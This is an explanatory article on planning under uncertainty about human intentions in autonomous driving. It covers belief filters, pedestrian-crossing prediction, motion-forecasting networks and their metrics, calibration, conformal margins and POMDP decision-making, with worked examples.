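# Planning under uncertainty about human intentions in autonomous driving

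## What does a self-driving car have to work out about the people around it?

Planning under uncertainty about human intentions in autonomous driving means choosing a car's movements before knowing what the people nearby will do. A self-driving car can measure where a pedestrian is standing but not whether she is about to cross, and it has to choose a speed before it finds out. It faces the same problem with a driver who may or may not let it merge. Researchers approach this problem using probability theory, control engineering and game theory. A slow collision in California in 2016 illustrates the problem.

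On 14 February 2016, one of Google's test cars, a Lexus driving itself along El Camino Real in Mountain View, moved to the right-hand side of a wide lane to turn right at Castro Street. Sandbags around a storm drain blocked its way, so it stopped. The light turned green and a few cars passed on its left, then the car began angling back towards the middle of the lane at under 2 mph. A public bus was approaching from behind at about 15 mph. *Google Self-Driving Car Caused its First Accident* (Crowe, 2016) quotes the report to California's Department of Motor Vehicles, in which Google wrote that the test driver had seen the bus in the left mirror and believed it would stop or slow down. About three seconds later the car hit the side of the bus. The crash damaged the car's fender, a wheel and a sensor, but nobody was hurt.

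Google's fuller account is now available as *Scenes from the streets* (2016) from Waymo, the company that its car project became. The car had detected the bus behind it and "predicted that it would yield" because the car was in front. Google imagined that the bus driver had assumed the car would stay put. The company accepted some responsibility, replayed the incident and thousands of variations in a simulator, and changed the software so that its cars would expect buses and other large vehicles to yield less often than other traffic.

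The sensors worked, but the bus's position three seconds later depended on what its driver had decided to do. At 15 mph, a bus travels about 20 metres in that time.

### Position, intention, trait and trajectory

Brown, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer (2020), in *A Taxonomy and Review of Algorithms*, sorted 200 models of driver behaviour by what each one tries to infer. Their four core tasks map neatly onto the bus. (Engineers call the self-driving car whose decisions are at issue the ego vehicle.)

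| Quantity | What it describes | The bus on El Camino Real |
|---|---|---|
| Position, with speed and heading | Where a road user is now | Behind the ego vehicle, at about 15 mph |
| Intention | What the person is about to do or is heading for | Let the car in, or carry on |
| Driver trait | A lasting property that shapes behaviour | How readily this driver gives way |
| Future trajectory | The path over the next few seconds | Slowing behind the car, or drawing level with it |

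Sensors can measure the first row, but the car has to infer the rest from movement alone. In Brown and colleagues' mathematical framework, each driver observes the surroundings, updates an internal state (goals, traits, a mental picture of the traffic), and picks an action from that state, and the vehicle moves. The self-driving car sees only the last step and has to reason backwards. This is hard because a bus whose driver will yield looks exactly like one whose driver won't until somebody brakes. Even a correct guess about intention leaves the trajectory uncertain, because two drivers who both mean to yield may do it quite differently, one by easing off early and the other by braking late.

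Some intentions concern only the route, such as turning right at the next corner. Others, such as who goes first or which gap a merging car will take, also depend on the self-driving car. The bus driver presumably expected the Google car to stay behind the sandbags.

A driver's traits matter because they last, so seeing a driver close the gap on one merging car helps the next car predict what that driver will do. But traits are hard to identify. *Learning to Navigate Intersections with Unsupervised Driver Trait Inference* (2021) warns that hand-assigned labels will be noisy because individuals and cultures define driving styles differently. After the collision, Google adjusted what its car expects of a whole class of vehicle before the car has learned anything about the particular driver, which is much cruder than inferring traits.

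Context also helps a car predict what people might do. *Toward Fully Autonomous Driving* (Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues, 2026) compares two scenes with similar stretches of free road. In one, traffic is queuing in the right-hand lane of a highway. In the other, a school bus is waiting across from a school that has just let out, and children may come out from between the parked cars. The two scenes would look almost the same on a map that showed only the free road, but a human driver would drive through them at very different speeds.

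### The driving loop

Most self-driving systems handle this in a repeating cycle of perception, prediction, planning and action. Amazon Science's *How the Zoox robotaxi predicts everything, everywhere, all at once* describes the cycle at Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company. Perception finds and tracks the cars, cyclists and pedestrians. The system then draws the scene from above as an image with about 60 layers, one of which might record whether a pedestrian is holding a phone. A neural network turns that image into a multimodal prediction, meaning several distinct possible paths for each road user, each with a probability. The planner uses these predictions to choose the car's own path, and the car starts to follow it. The predictions reach up to about eight seconds ahead, and the system recomputes them every tenth of a second.

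The car has therefore replaced a forecast some 80 times by the time it reaches the last moment that forecast covers. Replanning this often lets it correct a lot of bad guesses, but doesn't shorten its stopping distance. A car at 30 mph that brakes at 6 metres per second squared needs about 15 metres to stop, so a better forecast that arrives when the pedestrian is 10 metres away comes too late for the car to stop before reaching them.

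*INTERACT* (2026) still describes perception, prediction, planning and control as the most common order in systems built from separate modules. Waymo has partly merged prediction and planning. According to its *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025), one model predicts what other road users will do and generates the car's own trajectory, which a separate onboard layer then checks.

### What a fixed prediction leaves out

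The usual order has a flaw, which *Forecasting Part 1* (Bagnell, 2021) explains most clearly. Bagnell was then chief scientist of Aurora, a self-driving company with a rival design to promote, but the argument holds up on its own.

Suppose a self-driving car is waiting to pull out onto a road where a driver, Alice, is approaching. Before planning, the system predicts that Alice will hold her speed. Under that forecast, every plan to pull out ends with Alice hitting the back of the car, so the planner rejects them all. In reality, Alice would slow down slightly when she saw the car pulling out. The forecast left out her response because it was made before there was a plan for her to respond to.

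A planner can overestimate the danger of a merge if it treats its forecast of the other driver as fixed. Suppose that in the recorded driving the system learned from, the expert went ahead of the merging car 80% of the time and yielded 20% of the time. The system then predicts that Alice, who is merging, will drop in behind with probability 0.8 and go first with probability 0.2. Bagnell assigns a penalty of 100 to a badly coordinated merge and 0 to a smooth one. If the planner treats those probabilities as fixed, going first has an expected penalty of 0.2 × 100 = 20, and yielding has an expected penalty of 0.8 × 100 = 80. But when Alice adapts to whatever the car does, as she did in the recordings, both penalties are 0. The 80/20 split came from the expert's habits, but the planner treats it as the odds of what Alice will do regardless of the car's actions.

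Bagnell accepts that advance forecasts still work over short spans, perhaps under two seconds, and for intentions that have nothing to do with the ego vehicle. For example, someone who plans to turn left at the lights will usually do so whatever the car behind them does.

Relying on a predicted response can also be dangerous. Google's car predicted that the bus would react to it by yielding, because the car was ahead, but the bus didn't yield. Ullrich and colleagues report the same pattern across the research literature, where a car tends to drive more aggressively when its predictions depend on its own plan, and more passively when they ignore it. *Active Interaction-Aware Model Predictive Path Integral via Ego-Conditioned Generative Predictions* (2026) points out that the problem is also circular, since the car needs a prediction in order to plan and the prediction depends on the plan.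 Planning first and predicting afterwards doesn't solve this, because the influence still runs only one way.

*Perfect Prediction or Plenty of Proposals?* (2025) gives some reason to doubt that better predictions would help much in practice. It tested planners that already combine prediction with planning, and found that they drove no better when given perfect predictions of what the other vehicles would do under a given plan. The information may matter less than Bagnell thinks, or these planners may consider too few manoeuvres to make use of it. The paper leans towards the second explanation, and adds that common benchmarks contain too little of the difficult interaction where the information should help.

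### What watching can and cannot settle

A car that doesn't know whether a driver will let it in can wait half a second and look again, but waiting doesn't help it predict whether a pedestrian will trip on the kerb. *Improving Automated Driving through Planning with Human Internal States* (Sunberg and Kochenderfer, 2020) uses the standard terms for this distinction, calling uncertainty *epistemic* if learning more can reduce it and *aleatory* if no knowledge can. The paper treats much of the uncertainty in driving as aleatory for practical purposes, but treats uncertainty about other drivers' hidden states, such as their intentions and aggressiveness, as epistemic.

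A car can only prepare for someone stumbling by leaving extra room, but when it doesn't know what someone intends, it can also act to find out. *Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes in Robotics* (Lauri, Hsu and Pajarinen, 2022) describes a car at a junction without signals that slows down at first to learn what the pedestrians and other drivers intend, and gets through sooner as a result.

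The two are harder to distinguish in the street than on paper. A pedestrian at the kerb may not have decided whether to cross. If she hasn't, the car has no settled intention to discover yet, and the best it can do is detect one quickly once she forms it.

### Belief, and how one observation changes it

The car represents such things with a *belief*, which is a probability distribution over whatever it cannot observe. It updates this belief using Bayes' rule as observations arrive.

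Take a pedestrian near the road. From experience with people in similar spots, the car starts with a probability of 0.1 that she will cross. She then takes a step towards the kerb. Suppose that such a step precedes 99% of crossings, and that 1% of the people who don't cross take one too. Then

$$P(\text{cross} \mid \text{step}) = \frac{0.99 \times 0.1}{0.99 \times 0.1 + 0.01 \times 0.9} = \frac{0.099}{0.108} \approx 0.92$$

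Counting people gives the same answer. Of 1,000 pedestrians, 100 cross, and 99 of those take the step. Of the 900 who don't cross, 9 also take the step. So 99 of the 108 people who take the step go on to cross. The absence of a step is also evidence. If she had stood still over the same interval, the belief that she would cross would have dropped to about 0.001.

Real cues are rarely this informative. If 60% of people who cross take the step, but 20% of people who don't cross also take it, seeing the step raises the estimated probability of crossing only from 0.1 to 0.25, so the prediction is still uncertain. It therefore depends heavily on how accurate those percentages are, which modern systems learn from recorded traffic.

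People also change their minds, so the full update adjusts the old belief for this before applying Bayes' rule. If 5% of people who intend to cross give up in each interval and 2% of the others decide to cross, a belief of 0.92 that someone intends to cross falls to about 0.87 before the next observation. Without this step, the car will be slow to detect that someone has turned back. Brown and colleagues describe this as the general weakness of methods that carry a belief forward, which retain useful evidence from long ago but may be slow to discard it. Methods that use only the last few moments can overreact to noise.

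In June, Waymo (2026) introduced ReD (Reference Driver), a model developed with TU Delft. ReD simulates a careful, competent driver who updates beliefs as a situation unfolds, manages uncertainty about what others intend, and brakes or swerves in response. Waymo uses it as a benchmark for how well its own cars avoid crashes.

The standard mathematical model for acting on an uncertain belief is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. Many systems don't go that far. *CoPlanner* (2025) notes that even planners that integrate prediction often use only the single most likely outcome when they decide. Google's 2016 post likewise mentions one prediction, that the bus would yield, and gives no probability for it. A car that had assigned a 95% probability to the bus yielding could still have had the same collision.

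### Why city streets are hard

On a busy street, a self-driving car has to predict what dozens of people will do at once. Waymo's *How we’ve built the World’s Most Experienced Urban Driver* (2021) describes San Francisco traffic with double-parked cars whose riders may hop out at any second and scooters that cut across on red. If 20 pedestrians line a block and each independently has a 2% chance of stepping into the road, the chance that at least one does is about 33%. The number of possible combinations of intentions grows even faster with the number of people. Ten people with two possible intentions each produce 1,024 combinations.

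Distances are also short. Someone a metre from the kerb who starts walking towards the road at a normal pace reaches it in about 0.7 seconds. In that time, a car at 25 mph travels 8 metres.

A self-driving car also has to work out whose turn it is to go. Traffic law settles many encounters, but plenty of streets have a blocked lane, a delivery van or a police officer waving people through against the lights. Hogan reported in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that Waymo recalled its robotaxis in November 2026, partly because of how they handled manually controlled intersections. People often settle who goes first with a glance. Amazon Science compares this to two strangers walking towards each other down the middle of a corridor, who see each other and both shift a little to the side. A robotaxi has no driver for a pedestrian to look at, so the car has to show what it is about to do mostly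 by how it moves.

### Safety against progress

A car that waited until it was sure of everyone on that block would hardly move. Sunberg and Kochenderfer observe that driving slowly and giving way is typically safer but less efficient, and that caution no human driver would show can itself be unsafe. In San Francisco, people have complained both that Waymo's cars are too cautious and that they are too aggressive. A reader quoted in Axios' *What San Francisco readers really think about Waymo* (2026) described them freezing or overreacting to minor obstacles and causing traffic jams. By then Waymo had made its cars "confidently assertive", as Chris Ludwick, a senior director of product management, put it in The Wall Street Journal's *Waymo’s Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (2025). Ludwick said the change was necessary for expanding in such a busy city, because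 cars that are too passive become disruptive. NPR's *Do Waymo self-driving vehicles need way more driving ettiquete?* (2025) linked the same change to abrupt lane shifts and illegal U-turns. By Waymo's own 2026 analysis, its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers over more than 220 million driverless miles, but that total includes miles from before and after the change, so it can't be used to judge the effect of the assertiveness. A pedestrian named Schreiber told the Journal that he was taken "off guard" when a Waymo began to accelerate as soon as he had cleared its front end, while he was still on the crosswalk.

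## How well can a car infer what people intend?

Engineers use recorded traffic in three main ways to estimate what people intend. The oldest methods keep a short list of possible intentions and update a probability for each. Pedestrian classifiers use cues in video, such as posture and gaze. The newest neural networks forecast paths for everyone nearby, usually without identifying an intention.

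### Filters over a short list

On a highway the list can be as short as three: keep the lane, change left, change right. Kılınç, Kleikamp and Viti (2026), in *Robust lane-change intention anticipation under uncertainty*, track these with a hidden Markov model, which treats the intention as a hidden state that may change from one video frame to the next. Each intention starts with a probability of one third. With every frame, 25 times a second, the belief becomes

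$$P(I_t \mid O_{1:t}) = \frac{1}{Z_t}\,P(O_t \mid I_t)\sum_{i} P(I_t \mid I_{t-1}=i)\,P(I_{t-1}=i \mid O_{1:t-1})$$

The sum adjusts for changes of mind, based on how often the intention changed in the recordings. The term before the sum is the probability of the latest measurements $O_t$ (the driver's speed and acceleration, and the gaps to neighbouring cars) if the driver has intention $I_t$. $Z_t$ makes the three probabilities add up to one.

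On drone recordings of highways, the better of the two versions correctly predicted whether a driver would change lanes within one second 99.5% of the time, within four seconds 95.2% of the time and within six seconds 89.2% of the time. These results make it look slightly more reliable than it would be on a real road, because half of the test cases were lane changes. At four seconds, it raised a false alarm for 1.7% of the drivers who stayed in lane. If only 5% of moments on a real road come before a lane change, about a quarter of its alarms would be false.

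The filter's memory also makes its estimates steadier, and they flipped about a third less often than those of a similar model that took the last few frames as one block. When Kılınç and colleagues removed all measurements for stretches of about a second, giving the simpler version a longer memory raised its accuracy from roughly 65% to 85%. In this model, "intending to change lanes" means only that a lane change follows, so a driver who wants to move over but is boxed in counts as keeping the lane.

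The same method works for driver traits. *Interactive Planning for Autonomous Urban Driving in Adversarial Scenarios* (Luo, Meghjani and colleagues, 2021) sorts drivers into four styles: normal, erratic in steering, erratic in speed, or erratic in both. A neural network classified each second of driving with 83% accuracy, against 64% for fixed rules, and a Bayes filter combined the classifications over time. A driver who wobbles within the lane looks much like one about to leave it, and in simulations, planners that assumed rational drivers tried to overtake such a car and hit it. The network produces a new classification every quarter of a second, so successive classifications rest largely on the same movement. Because the filter counts each one as new evidence, it can become too confident too soon.

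A trait such as how closely someone likes to follow can take any value in a range, so a short list of options can't represent it well. A particle filter keeps many guesses at the value, called particles, and simulates a driver for each. Suppose three equally weighted particles put a driver's preferred gap at 1, 1.5 and 2 seconds, and predict that she will brake at 0.2, 1.0 and 1.8 metres per second squared when a car pulls in ahead. She brakes at 1.1. If such predictions are typically off by about 0.5, the particles' weights change from a third each to 0.13, 0.63 and 0.24. The filter then copies particles with high weights, drops those with low weights and adds a little random variation. Real filters use hundreds or thousands of particles, but their estimates still depend on the driver model. If she was braking to look for a parking space, a filter that models only her preferred gap will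 attribute the braking to that gap.

### Pedestrians at the kerb

Most research on predicting whether a pedestrian will cross uses two dashcam video datasets. JAAD (Joint Attention in Autonomous Driving) has 346 short clips from North America and Europe, with behaviour labels for 686 pedestrians. PIE (Pedestrian Intention Estimation) has more than six hours of video and 1,842 pedestrians, but all of it was filmed in Toronto and, as *TrajFusionNet+* (2026) points out, in clear weather. In the standard test, a model gets 16 frames, about half a second of video, and must predict whether the person will cross one to two seconds later.

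A car needs to predict that someone will cross early enough to stop. Vinkestijn and You (2026), in *GLANCE-LT*, calculated that a surprised human driver needs 2.5 to 3.4 seconds to stop from speeds of 30 to 70 km/h, so they tested predictions up to four seconds ahead. Four seconds before the event, 73% of the people in the PIE dataset who went on to cross had their heads turned to the road, compared with 37% of those who didn't. Walking towards the road hardly distinguished the groups at that point (38% against 30%).

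Even a head turn is weak evidence that a pedestrian will cross. The pedestrian crosses in about 27% of the PIE test cases at four seconds. By Bayes' rule, the probability of crossing rises to about 42% if the pedestrian's head is turned, and to 32% if the pedestrian is moving towards the road.

Vinkestijn and You score models by AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random crosser above a random non-crosser, with 0.5 equivalent to guessing. TrEP, a 2023 model that uses only the pedestrian's position in the image and the car's speed, scored 0.87 at one second and 0.83 at four seconds on PIE. The same PIE-trained model scored only 0.61 and 0.47 on JAAD. They also adapted a vision-language model, a network that takes both images and text, and prompted it to check seven cues such as gaze, traffic lights and other people crossing. At four seconds, it scored 0.78 on PIE and 0.63 on JAAD. Combining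 it with TrEP gave the best four-second score on PIE, 0.84, but only 0.56 on JAAD. JAAD has just 59 test cases at four seconds, so those scores are rough, but TrEP did much worse on JAAD at every range.

When the vision-language model was retrained with one cue removed at a time, losing head and gaze did not lower its score at four seconds, but losing the car's own speed lowered it from 0.78 to 0.70. At two seconds, a prompt with speed as its only cue did as well as one with all seven. A likely explanation is that a person was driving the car that filmed PIE. The driver would have slowed for someone who looked about to cross, or for a red light that let people cross, so the car's speed already reflected a human judgement about the pedestrian. A self-driving car that learned this pattern could treat its own braking as evidence that people are about to step out.

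Results differ on how well vision-language models do without special training. *Pedestrian Intention Prediction via Vision-Language Foundation Models* (2025) found that the larger ones consistently beat vision-only models. The best vision-only model there was right 91% of the time on PIE but 73% on another dataset, FU-PIP. *Decoding Pedestrian Crossing Intention from Egocentric Vision via Vision Language Models* (2026), which used first-person video, found that off-the-shelf vision-language models did worse than a network built for the task, and that prompting them to reason step by step didn't help. After fine-tuning, the best of them beat that network by 9% in accuracy. Together with the GLANCE-LT results, this suggests that general knowledge of street scenes helps, but mostly after training on the task.

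### Forecasting everyone's path

The planner needs a position to avoid at each moment, which a yes-or-no prediction about whether someone will cross doesn't provide. To get these positions, most current systems, including Zoox's, use neural networks that make multimodal predictions.

*Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes Waymo's research version of a motion-forecasting model. Its inputs are the recent positions, headings, speeds and sizes of nearby road users, the shape of the road as line segments, and recent traffic light states. An encoder network turns five seconds of this history into a numerical description of the scene. A decoder then generates the next 11 seconds of movement in small steps, choosing each step from a fixed vocabulary, much as a language model chooses words. The design comes from MotionLM, a 2023 Waymo model.

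Some networks forecast each road user separately, including MTR, an influential model from 2022. This causes trouble wherever people have to take turns. Suppose two cars reach a junction together and each goes first half the time. Two separate forecasts of 50% imply a 25% chance that both go and a 25% chance that both wait, although the drivers nearly always sort it out. MotionLM and its successors forecast the road users jointly:

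$$p(A_1,\dots,A_T \mid S) = \prod_{t=1}^{T}\prod_{m=1}^{M} p(a_t^m \mid A_{<t}, S)$$

Here $S$ is the scene, $a_t^m$ is the movement of road user $m$ at step $t$, and $A_{<t}$ contains the earlier movements of all $M$ road users. Road users move independently within a step but can respond to each other at the next step. Running the model many times gives many complete futures, which the system groups into a handful.

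Most of these networks start afresh with each new set of observations, so their forecasts can change abruptly. *Learning Online Belief Prediction for Efficient POMDP Planning in Autonomous Driving* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2024) added a learned memory that carries the estimate of each person's intention forward, as a filter does, and takes account of what the self-driving car has just done. This made the forecasts more accurate and more consistent over time.

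### The training loss

Training adjusts a model to reduce a penalty called the training loss. Waymo's model uses cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the movement that followed. This penalty stays low over many cases only if the model's probabilities match how often each movement happens.

MTR and many similar models do something else. They output a fixed number of candidate paths, usually 64, each with a probability $\hat p_k$. The textbook loss would score all the candidates together:

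$$L_{\text{mixture}} = -\log \sum_{k} \hat p_k\, N(y \mid \hat y_k, \Sigma_k)$$

where $y$ is the path the person really took and $N$ is a bell curve around candidate $\hat y_k$. In practice this tends to pull all the candidates onto nearly the same path. So the models use a winner-take-all loss, which finds the candidate $k^*$ nearest to the real path and trains only that one:

$$L_{\text{winner}} = -\log \hat p_{k^*} - \log N(y \mid \hat y_{k^*}, \Sigma_{k^*})$$

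The candidates stay varied, but their probabilities become less reliable. *Rethinking Training & Inference for Forecasting* (Wu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) shows that this loss places the paths as a standard clustering method would, and tends to split one common behaviour across many candidates. For example, a car might turn right 60% of the time and go straight 40% of the time. If 30 candidates share the right turn at 2% each and four share going straight at 10% each, a planner that keeps the most probable few will pick all four straight paths before any right turn.

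Wu and colleagues tested this by retraining only the probabilities that Wayformer, another Waymo model, assigns to its 64 paths, leaving the paths unchanged. On nuScenes, a dataset from Boston and Singapore, the best of the five most probable paths originally ended 8.3 metres from where the vehicle actually went. Retraining reduced this error to 5.7 metres. On Waymo's data, the error fell only from 11.0 to 10.4 metres, and the share of complete misses rose.

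### Scoring the best of six guesses

The usual benchmarks don't do much to expose bad probabilities. The two best known are the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, with over 570 hours of driving, and Argoverse 2, with 250,000 scenarios. On Waymo's, a model typically gets one second of history and has to forecast the next eight, with up to six guesses per road user. A standard score is the minimum average displacement error:

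$$\text{minADE} = \min_{k \le 6}\; \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \lVert \hat y_k^{(t)} - y^{(t)} \rVert$$

The minADE score is the average distance between the closest predicted path and the actual path over the forecast. The minFDE score uses only the final position, and the miss rate is the share of cases where no prediction came close enough.

None of these metrics takes into account the probabilities a model assigns to its predicted paths. If a car goes straight 90% of the time and turns 10% of the time, a model that reverses those probabilities would be awful for planning. But it gets the same score as a model with the right probabilities, as long as both predict the same two paths.

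Weighting each guess's error by its probability, as Baniodeh and colleagues also do, doesn't fix this. Suppose the two paths are 10 metres apart on average and the real odds are 70 to 30. A forecast that gives those odds has an expected error of 4.2 metres. A forecast that gives the likelier path a probability of 100% has an expected error of only 3 metres, so overconfidence improves the score. Mean average precision (mAP), which Waymo's leaderboard uses, depends only on how the probabilities rank the guesses.

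The Brier version of minFDE adds a penalty of $(1-p)^2$, where $p$ is the probability assigned to the closest guess. With two guesses, the expected penalty is lowest when the assigned probabilities match each guess's actual chance of being closest. In Wu and colleagues' nuScenes results for MTR's five most probable paths, the penalty comes to about 0.65. A model that gave each of five guesses a 20% chance would get 0.64.

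Progress on the single-agent leaderboards has slowed. On Waymo's validation data, *Mode-as-Sequence* (2026) reached a soft mAP (a more lenient version of mAP, where higher is better) of 0.4562 and missed 12.1% of the time, compared with 0.4508 and 12.5% for QCNet, an established model from 2023. Forecasting two interacting road users together is far harder. One entry on Waymo's 2025 interaction benchmark missed 56% of the time, compared with 78% for the benchmark's simple baseline.

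Predictions still improve with scale. Baniodeh and colleagues trained 84 models on up to 447,000 hours of driving by Waymo's human drivers. The loss fell steadily as they used more computing power, roughly as a power law. Failures also fell in closed-loop tests, where the car's actions change what happens next in the simulation. The loss curve bends towards the end, which might mean the models were approaching the part of human behaviour that nobody can predict, or might reflect the limited inputs or repeated training data. For a given amount of computing, the best model was about 50 times smaller than the best language model would be, and needed correspondingly more data. The team suspects this is partly because uncommon manoeuvres take so many examples to learn.

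### Calibration

A planner that weighs one risk against another needs probabilities it can take at face value. Calibration means that they match observed frequencies: as *Understanding Model Calibration* (2025) explains it, rain should fall on about 70% of the days for which a forecaster gives a 70% chance. To check a pedestrian model, engineers group its forecasts by stated probability and count what happened. With invented numbers for 1,000 pedestrians:

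| Stated chance of crossing | Pedestrians | Crossed | Observed share | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 600 | 60 | 10% | 0 points |
| 30% | 200 | 90 | 45% | 15 points |
| 60% | 100 | 65 | 65% | 5 points |
| 90% | 100 | 80 | 80% | 10 points |

The usual summary is the expected calibration error, the average gap weighted by the number of cases. Here it is only 0.045, even though a car that relied on the 30% row would underestimate the danger from 200 people by a third.

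Something similar happened with the lane-change filter. Its calibration error was only 0.056, but when it assigned a lane change a probability between 0.2 and 0.4, drivers changed lanes much more often than predicted. Kılınç and colleagues reduced the error to 0.022 with isotonic regression, which uses a separate set of recordings to learn how to bring the predicted probabilities closer to the observed frequencies without changing their order. Accuracy also rose slightly.

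Good calibration alone doesn't make a forecast useful. A model that gave every pedestrian in PIE a 27% chance of crossing would be almost perfectly calibrated at four seconds, but it wouldn't help a planner tell which pedestrians are more likely to cross. The correction also holds only for traffic like that in the recordings it was based on. *Trends in Motion Prediction Toward Deployable and Generalizable Autonomy* (2025), a survey, reports that motion predictors often overestimate uncertainty in familiar scenes and underestimate it in new, complex or interactive ones, which is the opposite of what safety requires.

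### Error margins from past mistakes

Conformal prediction leaves the forecast alone and draws a margin around it, based on how wrong earlier forecasts were. Binny and Dixit (2025), in *Who Moved My Distribution?*, give the standard recipe. Collect $K$ past cases, measure how far each forecast was from the real position, and sort the errors from smallest to largest. To miss at most a share $\epsilon$ of new cases, use the error at rank

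$$\lceil (K+1)(1-\epsilon) \rceil$$

A car can use past forecast errors to set a margin around another road user's forecast position. With 99 past errors and a target of missing at most 10% of the time, the margin is the 90th smallest error. If that error is 1.8 metres, the car treats everything within 1.8 metres of the forecast position as possibly occupied. A new error is equally likely to fall anywhere in the ordering, so it has a 90% chance of being no larger than the 90th. With eight or fewer past errors, the method can't give a finite margin for this target. The method works even with a poor predictor, but the margin is larger.

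However, the 90% is an average over everyone. If 3% of pedestrians are running for a bus, the margin could cover only 30% of the runners and 92% of everyone else and still meet its target. For the 90% to hold, new cases must also come from the same mix as the old ones. *When Environments Shift* (2026) lists traffic density, visibility and social norms among the things that can change the mix, and moving to another city could easily change all three.

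The car's own driving can also change the mix of behavior it encounters. Engineers record its prediction errors while it drives one way, then use them to set a safety margin that makes it keep further away from people. People respond to the extra distance, so their movements no longer match the recordings. Recalibrating on new recordings changes the margin, which changes the driving again. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (2025) describes this loop.

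Binny and Dixit measured the effect with simulated vehicles that avoided one another. With three vehicles, all using margins, the miss rate was 40.4% against a target of 10%, though the margins still cut collisions from 35% of runs to 2.3%. With two vehicles, the miss rate was only 0.3% against a target of 15%, and the needlessly large margin left some runs in deadlock. Repeating the calibration over four rounds, and retraining the predictor each time, reduced the miss rate with three vehicles to 7.1% and eliminated the collisions. Without retraining, the margins began to shift again if the rounds continued. Their proof that the process converges requires each change in the margin to cause a smaller change in the next one, and the simulations don't show whether human drivers react mildly enough for this to hold.

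*Chance-Constrained Neural MPC under Uncontrollable Agents via Sequential Convex Programming* (2025) tries to avoid repeated calibration by dividing situations into regions and setting a more cautious margin in each. The method assumes that a new driving style mainly changes which situations occur, while the errors within similar situations stay about the same. That assumption may fail once people learn how the cars behave. For example, pedestrians who have learned that a robotaxi always brakes for them may walk out where they would have waited for a human driver.

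## Why is it not enough to act on the most likely intention?

If a pedestrian has a 10% chance of crossing, her most likely intention is to stay on the pavement. A car that acted only on that intention would drive on, and if the forecasts are well calibrated, about one in ten such pedestrians would step out in front of it. Acting only on the most likely intention ignores how bad a mistake would be and whether the car could find out more before it commits.

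Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, gave the example of a robot lost in an office building. They wrote that acting on its most probable location may sometimes work but is "not sufficient in general", because the robot may do better to look for a landmark first. Their paper is a standard account of the POMDP, in which the planner weighs every possibility at once.

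### The parts of the model

A POMDP has seven parts. The example below, a car turning at a T-junction without traffic lights, comes from *Belief State Planning for Autonomously Navigating Urban Intersections* (Bouton, Cosgun and Kochenderfer, 2017).

| Part | Meaning | At the T-junction |
|---|---|---|
| States $s$ | Everything that matters, visible or not | Where each car is and how it is moving, plus each driver's hidden behaviour (constant speed or constant acceleration) |
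| Actions $a$ | What the ego vehicle can do | Brake hard, brake moderately, hold speed or accelerate |
| Transition model $T(s' \mid s,a)$ | How likely each next state is | How the cars move over the next quarter of a second, with some chance that a driver changes behaviour |
| Observations $o$ | What the sensors report | Measured positions, headings and speeds |
| Observation model $Z(o \mid s',a)$ | How likely each observation is in each state | Typical errors of 0.1 metres and 0.1 metres per second |
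| Reward $R(s,a)$ | How good or bad each step is | +100 for getting across, −2,000 for a collision, about −5 for each step taken |
| Discount $\gamma$ | A number up to 1 that makes later rewards count for less | Getting across soon is worth more than getting across later |

The rewards determine how the planner weighs safety against time. Waiting loses about 5 points per quarter-second, or 20 points a second, so a collision counts the same as 100 seconds of delay, ignoring the discount. On a real street, that would give far too little weight to safety. Bouton and colleagues chose the numbers to keep the different outcomes orders of magnitude apart.

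The hidden part of the state can include more than intentions. Lauri and colleagues also list the areas that buildings and other vehicles block from view, so the same model can represent a child who may be standing behind a van.

After taking action $a$ and observing $o$, the car updates its belief $b$ to

$$b'(s') = \frac{Z(o \mid s',a)\sum_{s} T(s' \mid s,a)\,b(s)}{P(o \mid b,a)}$$

This works like the lane-change filter, except that it also includes the car's own action. If pedestrians tend to hang back when a car speeds up, the update can account for the car's acceleration when a pedestrian stops.

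A policy gives an action for every belief the car might come to hold. The best policy satisfies the Bellman equation:

$$V^*(b) = \max_a \Big[\sum_s b(s)R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_o P(o \mid b,a)\,V^*(b_{a,o})\Big]$$

$V^*(b)$ is the total reward the car can expect from belief $b$ if it acts optimally from then on, and $b_{a,o}$ is its updated belief. The first sum is the immediate reward, averaged over everything that might be true. The second covers everything the car might observe next and assumes the car will then choose the best action for its new belief, so the total includes the value of learning. Kaelbling and colleagues point out that a POMDP does not distinguish actions that change the world from actions that gather information, since most do some of both.

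The equation is too hard to solve exactly for most driving problems, so planners approximate it. The equation also scores a plan by its average result, while some planners limit the chance of a collision or give extra weight to the worst outcomes.

### Go, stop or slow down

Suppose a pedestrian at the kerb will cross with probability 0.1. In this invented example, going carries a penalty of 1,000 if she crosses and none if she doesn't. Stopping carries a penalty of 6 for lost time. Slowing down carries a penalty of 1, after which the car observes her once more and must either go or stop. The car chooses its actions to minimize the expected total penalty, with no discount for later penalties.

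Going now carries an average penalty of 0.1 × 1,000 = 100, and stopping now carries a penalty of 6. A car that assumes the most likely intention expects her to stay put, so it calculates no penalty for going and goes.

The cost of slowing depends on how good the observation is. Say it is right 99% of the time, for people who cross and people who don't. Over 1,000 such encounters:

- Slowing costs 1,000 in total.
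- The observation flags 99 of the 100 people who cross and 9 of the 900 who don't. The car stops for all 108, at a cost of 648.
- The car goes in the other 892 cases and hits the one person the observation missed, at a cost of 1,000.

The total is 2,648, or 2.65 per encounter, so slowing is the best choice. If the observation is right only 95% of the time, the car stops for 140 people and hits five. The average cost rises to 6.84, so stopping at once is better.

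### What an observation is worth

The value of information is how much the expected outcome improves when the car can observe something before it commits. Without an observation, the car's best option here is to stop, at a cost of 6. With a free observation that was right 99% of the time, the expected cost would be 1.65, so the observation is worth 4.35. An observation that was right 95% of the time is worth only 0.16. Kaelbling and colleagues note that gathering information makes sense only if it is worth more than it costs. Either observation costs 1, so only the 99% one is worth making.

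In this example, slowing is worthwhile if the observation is right more than about 95.8% of the time. Below about 94.8%, the observation doesn't help, because even after a reassuring result the risk is high enough that the car should stop. The best vision-only model in one of the PIE pedestrian tests was right 91% of the time. If it were equally accurate for people who crossed and people who didn't, a single look with it wouldn't help this car.

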